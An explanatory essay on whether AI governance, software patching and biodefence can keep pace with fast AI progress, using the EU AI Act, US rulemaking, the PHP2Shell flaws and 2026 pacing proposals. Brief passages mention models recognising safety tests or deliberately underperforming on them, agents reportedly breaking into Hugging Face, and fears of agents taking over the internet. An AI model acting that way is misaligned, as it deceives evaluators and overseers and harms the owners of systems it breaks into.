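In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but couldn't tell what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. The company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, hoping this information would help lawmakers write stricter rules later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and worries that governments' first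 steps are at least a year behind the technology. He has a stake in the question, since the rules would bind Anthropic and its competitors.

### How long does a law take?

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The application dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Act including provisions establishing a European Artificial Intelligence Board* and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act.

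| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament agrees its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a deal |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council approve the text |
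| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

The law took about 40 months to get from proposal to entry into force. Companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, then got another 40 months before their main duties begin, making the total more than six and a half years.

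The European Union said the postponement happened because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. It did not give rapid progress in AI as the reason.

In the United States, Congress often leaves the details of a law to federal agencies. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and then publishes a final version. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 such rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), though they were not a representative sample. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The four from a financial regulator averaged just over a year, while the four from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years.

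Other counts differ, partly because they start at different points. Public Citizen (2016) found that rules with large economic effects that agencies completed in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that Public Citizen counted from when an agency first listed a rule on its agenda. The Cato Institute gives a median of only 401 days, but it counts from the first published notice, by which time an agency may have been working on the rule for years. A median is also less sensitive than an average to a few extreme cases, such as the ten years regulators spent deciding how much of peanut butter must be peanuts. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) reports that Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied how long agencies take and found evidence against the idea that the system is broken.

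For a new danger from AI, the longer counts are more relevant, because the danger can begin before an agency publishes its first notice. If the agency lacks the legal power to act, the delay also includes the time Congress takes to grant that power.

### Do six doublings make a law out of date?

If the time horizon of the best AI models doubles every seven months, it grew roughly 50-fold (about six doublings) in the 40 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings) before a law that took as long entered into force.

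These figures measure how much AI changed, not how much of the law stopped working. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour doesn't go out of date when carmakers double the top speed of their cars, and a rule against discrimination in hiring can apply to a weak model or a strong one. Rules go out of date faster if they name a particular technology or prescribe a particular test. If a law required developers to run a specific safety test, for example, one new model could make the test useless by recognising it and behaving well only while being tested.

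The EU's AI Act has kept up with some developments in AI but not others. The Commission proposed it 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. A faster process might have produced a law that left those models out. After the law was in force, apps that make fake nude images of real people spread widely. The EU had to add a ban on AI systems that produce such images without consent, citing technological and social developments since it adopted the act.

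To show that a law is out of date, a critic has to point to a harm that it should prevent but doesn't, or a duty that no longer serves its purpose. Amodei says that Anthropic has had such problems several times with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that when the list of requirements is fixed, things that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The figure is his impression, but the problem would be worse in a law, because laws are harder to amend than company policies.

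### When governments act fast

US agencies can issue a rule without asking for comments first if they have good cause, such as an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted between three and ten major rules issued this way each year before the Covid pandemic, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Fifty-five of the rules responded to the pandemic. Thirty of those set up loans for small businesses, and Congress had told the agency in charge to skip the usual notice.

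Agencies issued the pandemic rules quickly, but only a third of the rules included information on their economic effects, compared with 93 percent of similar rules before and after the emergency. Agencies nearly always invited comments after issuing the rules, but more than half of the interim rules GAO examined never led to a revised final rule, so it is hard to tell whether anyone acted on the comments.

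Legislatures can also move quickly. In 2008, the US Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, even though the House of Representatives voted down the first version. Regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months.

The European Union amended the AI Act about five times as fast as it passed the original. The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), is dated 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before the rules it postponed would have applied. Lawmakers still consulted widely. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists opinions from the European Central Bank, two EU advisory bodies and several parliamentary committees. Lawmakers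 can probably agree more easily to give companies more time than to give them new duties, but the amendment also contained the ban on fake nude images, so they can add protections quickly too.

A US president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

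American states have acted faster than Congress. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Amodei lists SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that make AI developers more transparent. Disclosure is easier to agree on than a power to block a model, and legislators had already worked through many of the issues while debating SB 1047.

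Diplomats have also acted within months, but they have not produced binding rules. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, the US Treasury Secretary said the two countries' leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.

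Most of these governments already had the legal power, an existing law to amend or the remains of an earlier bill. Usually only a few people had to agree, or a crisis or deadline made it obvious that delay would be harmful. Governments could prepare for AI by giving regulators emergency powers. But they can't make the damage visible before it happens, and an emergency response helps only if the first harm leaves time for one. A fast-spreading cyberattack might leave only hours to respond, whereas Congress had weeks to rescue the banks.

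### Which steps could AI shorten?

Regulators could use AI to draft rules faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

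Suppose a rule takes four years, two of them before the agency publishes its proposal. If AI cut those two years to 30 days of drafting and 90 days of White House review, the whole process would take about 28 months, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Even an instant proposal would only double the speed. The real gain could be smaller, because agencies spend much of the early period gathering evidence. For example, two drinking-water rules in GAO's 2009 sample relied on the work of an expert panel that had met years before.

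Consultation is slow partly because somebody has to read the comments. One of the interim rules GAO examined drew more than 120,000 of them. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about five years of full-time work. Agencies already use AI to sort comments, and it could also help the public understand and respond to long proposals.

But some of the delay is deliberate. People need time to hear about a proposal, work out how it would affect them and organise a response. GAO notes that, according to courts, this produces better rules, treats the people affected more fairly and makes agencies more accountable. Major rules also normally take effect only after 60 days, which gives Congress a chance to reject them. If an agency used AI to shorten these periods, the public and Congress would have less say.

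Removing procedural steps might also save less time than it seems. Public Citizen found that rules with extra steps, such as an additional round of public notice, took longer. Legal Planet points out that agencies may add the extra notice because a rule is already complicated or contentious, in which case the rule would be slow even without it.

Bargaining took up much of the AI Act's 40 months. The Council needed more than 19 months to agree on its own position, and Parliament needed nearly 26. AI can translate drafts and suggest compromises, but it can't make governments want the same thing. American courts have also struggled to agree on their own rules for AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that people disagree about the burden on lawyers and even how to define AI, and that officials are close to shelving the project.

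Court review can delay a rule after an agency has finished it. AI could help lawyers search documents and prepare arguments, but judges still have to hear both sides. If the government alone had good AI, it could overwhelm people who challenge its decisions. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Enforcement adds more delay. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but HaystackID reports that the EU's AI Office got its full powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines only a year later. When a national authority asks the office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. At the faster growth rate, the time horizon doubles during that wait. AI could help inspectors sift through documents, but an agency still has to hire inspectors and get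 access to the models.

### Objections to AI-drafted rules

Many objections to the Transportation Department's plan concern checking the drafts. At a staff demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing rules. Its sample looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the text that would become law. Employees told ProPublica that mistakes in rules on aircraft, pipelines or trains could lead to injuries and deaths. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check more drafts. Zerzan, who said "We want good enough," seemed untroubled by this.

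Faster drafting could also lead to more lawsuits, and an agency saves no time on a rule that a court later overturns. Agencies have to give reasons for their rules, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI will make decisions harder to explain and defend. Former officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn rules that agencies wrote with AI.

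People who want to challenge such a rule may not know that AI helped write it. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises a paper in which the law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies don't disclose which rules they drafted with AI and that readers often can't tell. This secrecy also makes the other objections hard to test, because researchers can't compare the error rates of rules written with and without AI.

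In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel doubts that more capable agencies will make better decisions. He argues that if their incentives stay the same, AI may just help them write better-looking justifications for what they already wanted to do. He would hold agencies accountable for the results of their rules.

Faster rulemaking does not always mean more protection, because agencies can use the same tools to repeal rules. A leaked 2025 presentation from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Anyone making a relative rate argument that treats regulation as a safeguard therefore has to consider how agencies will use the extra speed.

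### Rules written to adapt

Lawmakers can avoid some delay by agreeing in advance what will happen when AI reaches a certain level of capability. For example, if a law requires outside testing once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, the duty begins whenever such a model appears, whether that takes five years or one. If AI advances faster, the requirement takes effect sooner, though the testing itself still takes time.

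Existing triggers mostly use computing power, which is easier to measure than ability. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model normally counts as posing a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold can go out of date as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, then after two years they could match a model just over the threshold with a ninth of the computing power, well below the threshold.

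A trigger based on measured ability avoids that problem but depends on good tests. A model may recognise a test or deliberately do badly on it, and a company may interpret borderline results in its own favour. For example, Anthropic and METR read the evidence differently when judging whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Amodei would use both computing power and test results to regulate models. He would require outside tests of any model above a computing-power threshold, covering four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Because the threshold would determine only which models are tested, lawmakers could set it low and accept some unnecessary tests.

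Lawmakers can also leave details to people who can change them without passing a new law. The European Union lets the Commission update independent assessors' list of AI technologies as the technology advances. But delegating the details can shift the delay to whoever has to write them. The AI Act relied on standards bodies for the details, and their late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

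"Soft law" is faster still. It consists of guidelines, codes of conduct and other commitments that governments don't directly enforce. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, recommends it for AI as a badly flawed form of governance that is perhaps still better than the alternatives. It suits companies that already want to behave well, but a company can ignore a guideline when it gains by doing so.

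Agencies could also prepare for beneficial advances. Amodei worries that drug regulators, whose process typically takes seven to eight years, will be overwhelmed if AI produces many more promising drugs. He suggests that they decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept a computer simulation instead of an animal test. They could then drop the slower test as soon as the simulation proved reliable.

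An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a law again. It helps most with rules that may become useless or burdensome, since these disappear unless somebody defends them. It is risky for a safeguard, because the protection also disappears if lawmakers can't agree. In 1994, the US Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. Lawmakers who want a review without that risk can schedule one and keep the old rule in force until they replace it.

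## Does AI speed up attackers more than defenders?

Computer security might speed up as much as the dangers it guards against, because programmers can repair their own software without waiting for a new law. An AI that finds flaws in a program helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Which group gains more depends largely on what each has to do after a flaw is found.

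After finding a flaw, an attacker has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have to write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every machine that runs the program. The table shows how much AI had sped up each step by late 2026, based mainly on one well-documented case involving two flaws in the programming language PHP.

| Step | Has AI sped it up? | What still takes time |
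|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Yes, an audit can take days | Sorting real flaws from false reports |
| Write an attack | Yes, especially once a fix is public | Adapting the attack to each kind of target |
| Write a fix | Partly, by checking and grouping reports | Agreeing on trade-offs and writing the code |
| Test it | Not clear | Making sure other software still works |
| Install it everywhere | No clear sign yet | Distributors, busy owners, forgotten equipment |

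### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use PHP. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let someone run code on a server without logging in. In one of them, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later use it as if it were complete.

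Most of the dates below come from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Information on the early attack attempts comes from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and an Amazon report quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Information on the early release comes from Barnes's *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026), and the last two rows come from Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026).

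| Date (2026, except the first) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory flaw |
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit, using AI |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw, and Calif shows a way to break in |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' official identification numbers begin to circulate online |
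| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | OffSeq's decoy servers receive their first attack-like request |
| 21 October, before 08:00 UTC | The software distributor Chainguard releases the fix early |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP project releases the fixes |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaks into most of a group of 24 firewalls |
| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to install the fixes |

Calif took at most 12 days to find a way in, and releasing a fix took another 71. If AI had done Calif's work instantly, the whole process would have taken 71 days instead of up to 83, making it at most 1.17 times as fast.

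The longest delay had come earlier. The first signs of the memory flaw appeared in 2024, but every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on one, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the PHP Foundation calls a "structural failure". The team is now changing its procedures so that a majority can decide. AI unexpectedly helped the defenders here, because a working attack ended the doubt about whether the flaw mattered, and fixing it became the top priority that day.

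Even a finished fix takes time to reach users. The PHP project publishes source code, which most people get through a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat or inside a ready-made software package. Volker Dusch, who works on AI security at the Foundation, told Barnes that the fix had to pass through all of these channels. The team also worked with companies such as Cloudflare so that their firewalls could protect websites that were slow to update.

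Telling many organisations about a vulnerability early lets their customers update at once, but any of those organisations may leak it. If 50 organisations each have a 1 percent chance of leaking it, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. According to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026), Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which helped others develop their own attacks. The PHP project brought its release forward by a day. Chainguard then published the fix more than six hours before everyone else, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it.

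### How fast were attacks and installations?

The first attack-like request reached OffSeq's decoys about seven hours after the leak began and 16 hours before the fix. Amazon's decoy had received one three days before the leak, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. The time from official disclosure to the first attempt was therefore about minus four days. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports "mass activity" soon after the release.

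These figures count attempts, not break-ins. OffSeq's decoys only imitated PHP servers, so nobody could have broken into them this way, and Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempts it recorded would have worked on real systems.

Installation times varied much more. The hosting company DreamHost had updated its entire network by the day after the release. Federal agencies had eight days to update. Many other operators spent the first day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) notes that an organisation's size may greatly affect how quickly it can respond.

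Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix. A separate count found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the PHP project no longer supports. Some of those may still be safe, because the team helped others adapt the fix for older versions.

If half of all machines install a fix within a week and the other half never do, making installation ten times faster protects the first half up to about six days sooner and does nothing for the second. An average installation time would hide this difference.

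### What has happened since?

By October 26, the security writer Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of successful attacks on decoys but not of any real breach. Three days later, Greig reported that the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. Greig also described a campaign that the firm Dream uncovered and attributed to a Chinese attacker.

That attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 targets in four countries, and compromised 24 of them. (Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) counts 25 servers.) The attacker had adapted the exploit to one manufacturer's firewall and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control. On 22 of the compromised firewalls, the attacker only left a hidden program for getting back in later. The attacker also stole passwords and keys from the other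 two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

In another case, attackers who showed signs of using AI agents reached password data and login secrets at a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

The mass break-ins that many people feared did not follow in October. On October 30, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted them. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

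The quick response probably helped, but the flaws were also hard to exploit. According to an explanation Tsai links to, an attack has to hit the same slot on a server twice. This is feasible on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website, where every new request changes the order. The security firm Wiz knew of no public exploit that worked against an arbitrary target. If up to half of vulnerable systems never get a fix, fast patching can't be the only reason so few attacks succeeded. The next flaw may be easier to exploit, and then the same response might be too slow. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, since an attacker who only leaves a way back in causes no visible damage.

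### More searching helps attackers first, then defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders haven't found. As long as neither side has found them all, the expected number is

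A × (N − D) / N.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the two sides will mostly find different ones, so attackers can use about 9 that defenders missed. If better tools let each side find 50, attackers can use 25. If each side finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More searching therefore helps attackers until each side has found half of the flaws, and helps defenders after that.

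Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap in the defender's line, but when they are large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

Equal speedups can help either side in this model, depending on how many flaws remain, whereas in a simple race between a danger and a safeguard they don't change which arrives first. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is rarely true of software.

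Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year and defenders remove a quarter of all flaws each year. The total settles at 400, because defenders then remove 100 a year, as many as programmers add. If AI lets defenders remove half of the flaws each year instead, the total falls to 200. But if AI also leads programmers to write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the total goes back to 400. Defenders gain in the long run only if AI increases the share of flaws they remove by a larger factor than it increases the number of flaws added each year, which is more likely if AI writes safer code.

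Old software has many existing flaws to work through. The PHP flaws had gone unfixed for more than a decade, and the same programming mistake appeared in many places. Dusch told Barnes that missing one instance would have meant another release. On November 23, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the same attack path.

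Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders are more likely to have already found any flaw that an attacker finds. The PHP case is some evidence of this overlap, because Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. But both were examining PHP closely at the time, so the case may overstate how much independent searchers' findings overlap. The matching reports also suggest that an attacker with similar tools could have found the flaw during the 71 days before the fix.

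### Finding a flaw doesn't close it

The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. But PHP's developers found signs of the memory flaw about two years before they fixed it, and many machines will keep running the old code.

For a machine that nobody updates, more searching by defenders makes things worse, because each published fix shows attackers where a flaw was. Dusch warned that people can now turn a fix into an exploit much faster than before. Suppose attackers can do this with every fix. They can then use any flaw that either side has found against a machine that never gets updates. For a program with 100 flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions give these results:

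| Flaws each side finds | Usable against an updated machine | Usable against a machine that never gets updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 9 | 99 |

When each side goes from finding 10 flaws to finding 90, the updated machine stays about as safe as before, but attackers can use five times as many flaws against the one that doesn't get updates. Much of the equipment at risk is easy to forget. Sanabria points out that 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and many office appliances may run PHP, but considers these low risks as long as strangers can't reach them over a network. Owners may also be able to disconnect or replace devices that will never get a fix.

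Defenders are also limited by the time people have to write fixes, especially in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Between July 1 and October 21, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. At two hours each, those reports would have taken at least five weeks of one person's working time. AI helps the team check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. As in code review, a large volume of AI-generated work can leave people with less time for more important tasks.

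PHP was better able to fix its flaws than many projects, because the Foundation could pay several developers to work on them full time, and eventually on weekends too. The Foundation says it could not have done this without its funding. A volunteer with another job might have taken much longer than 71 days, or never fixed the flaw.

### Can early access give defenders a lead?

If attackers and defenders will eventually have the same tools, AI companies can help defenders by giving them the tools first. In the model, if both sides have found 50 of 100 flaws, attackers can use 25. If defenders have instead found 90, attackers can use only 5.

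In 2026, AI companies gave some defenders early access to strong models, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei writes that this model transformed cybersecurity and showed that leading models pose very real risks to the field. The PHP Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. The foundation later used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, and joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which led to Calif's audit.

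The programme's clearest result for PHP was the discovery that the memory flaw was exploitable, and the fix that followed. The Foundation credits reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not the earlier Mythos scan, with revealing how serious the problem was. Access to a strong model may therefore do little unless skilled people know what to look for. Dusch praised the researchers for using AI to improve their work instead of handing their thinking over to it.

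If defenders get a model before attackers, their head start also has to last long enough to cover the slow steps. The release came 83 days after Calif's audit began, so a three-month head start would have left defenders about a week to install it. Early access would help defenders more if companies also paid people to write and distribute fixes.

Attackers already have capable tools, though these tools may be older than the ones defenders get. Dream found that the firewall attacker had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and Greig reports evidence that the attacker used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Neither account measures how much time the tools saved.

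### When the attack itself is slow

Attackers have bottlenecks too, especially when they need to deceive people. Suppose hackers planning a theft need 20 weeks to win people's trust and two weeks for the technical work. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster, the total falls only from 22 weeks to 20.2. But AI could also let the same hackers run many false identities at once, which would increase the number of victims even though each deception would take as long as before.

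People also remain involved in some attacks that rely heavily on AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, using AI to break into systems and steal data while a person approved its actions. Approval slows the criminals down, but they can drop it whenever they trust their tools enough. They can do this more easily than PHP's developers could skip their checks, because criminals don't have to worry about breaking a customer's website.

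### Why biology may favour attackers more

Amodei thinks serious biological risks from AI may soon follow the risks to computer security. AI could speed up the design of both a dangerous virus and a vaccine against it, although making the virus would still take laboratory skill. But once a virus is spreading, it copies itself, while people have to test the vaccine, then make and deliver every dose.

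Suppose doctors discover an outbreak when 100 people have caught the virus, and cases double every week. If nothing slowed it down, it would reach nearly 7 billion people in 26 weeks. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in about nine months, which would be too late. If they could approve one in two months, as Amodei thinks would have been possible for Covid, about 50,000 people would have caught the virus before approval. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other or become immune, but the example shows how much the slow steps matter. Designing the vaccine in a day instead of a week would save less time than one doubling takes, while approving it seven months sooner would save enough time for about 30 doublings, more than the outbreak needs to reach everyone.

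In biology, defenders may also never reach the stage at which more searching favours them. A programmer who finds a flaw can remove it from every copy of the program that gets updated, but a biologist who discovers that people are vulnerable to a new virus can't remove the vulnerability in the same way, and publishing the discovery might help an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result for software doesn't show that the balance would eventually shift towards defenders in biology.

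Some defences don't depend on knowing which virus will come. Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne viruses, much as a firewall rule can block an attack before the software is patched. Governments can do the slowest physical work before an outbreak by building vaccine factories and stockpiling masks. Amodei suggests that reforming how medicines are approved could also help with biological defence.

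## Would slowing AI development let the slower processes catch up?

When a safeguard falls behind, people can speed it up or slow AI down. The second approach, called pacing, means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2026 the laboratories' leaders began calling for limits themselves.

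### What the laboratories propose

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company leads. An agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Inspectors would also have to find secret training runs, which are far easier to hide than missile silos.

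According to Nolan (2026), more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government in late July to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for an actual slowdown. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees to verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said he had changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group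 of agents could take over the entire internet.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who had led work on AI safety laws also asked the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework.

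In November, Pachocki proposed ceilings that all developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one shared measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say where the first ceiling should be or when it would take effect. The milestone may be harder to define than the ceiling because there is still no accepted measure of how well people understand AI.

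*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit under which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build even more capable ones for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### How much time would this buy?

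In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay from each waiting period. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
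| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

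In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter if researchers kept making progress with the previous model during each wait.

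A process that runs on calendar time gains the whole delay. Anthropic's examples are elections, which a constitution schedules, and the effects of taking a drug for decades. How much the delay helps depends on how long the process takes. A five-month delay is more than twice the 71 days the PHP project needed to release its fix, but about a fifth of the 24 months the Swedish researchers had to wait for interval cancers, and an eighth of the 40 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force. With elections, a few months may make no difference, or may let people vote before a powerful new system arrives instead of after.

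Slowing AI development helps less with research that needs stronger models, because researchers can't directly study a fault that appears only in models nobody has built. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

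A slowdown may also delay the AI tools that speed up safety research. The waiting period partly avoids this, because it restricts only capability research. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of both kinds of research. During a 90-day wait, safety researchers could do work that used to take 180 days, while capability researchers continued at the old pace. But someone would have to decide which projects count as safety research, and many projects help both fields.

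### Three ways to close the gap

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that make AI development safer. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. When a safeguard needs to be ready before a danger arrives, safety progress brings the safeguard forward, capability restraint postpones the danger, and risk evaluation helps people judge whether the safeguard will be ready in time.

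Suppose a dangerous system is 24 months away and the method for controlling it is 30 months away. Developers could postpone the system by six months, make the safety research 25 percent faster, or do some of each. If the method is really 36 months away, neither measure is enough on its own.

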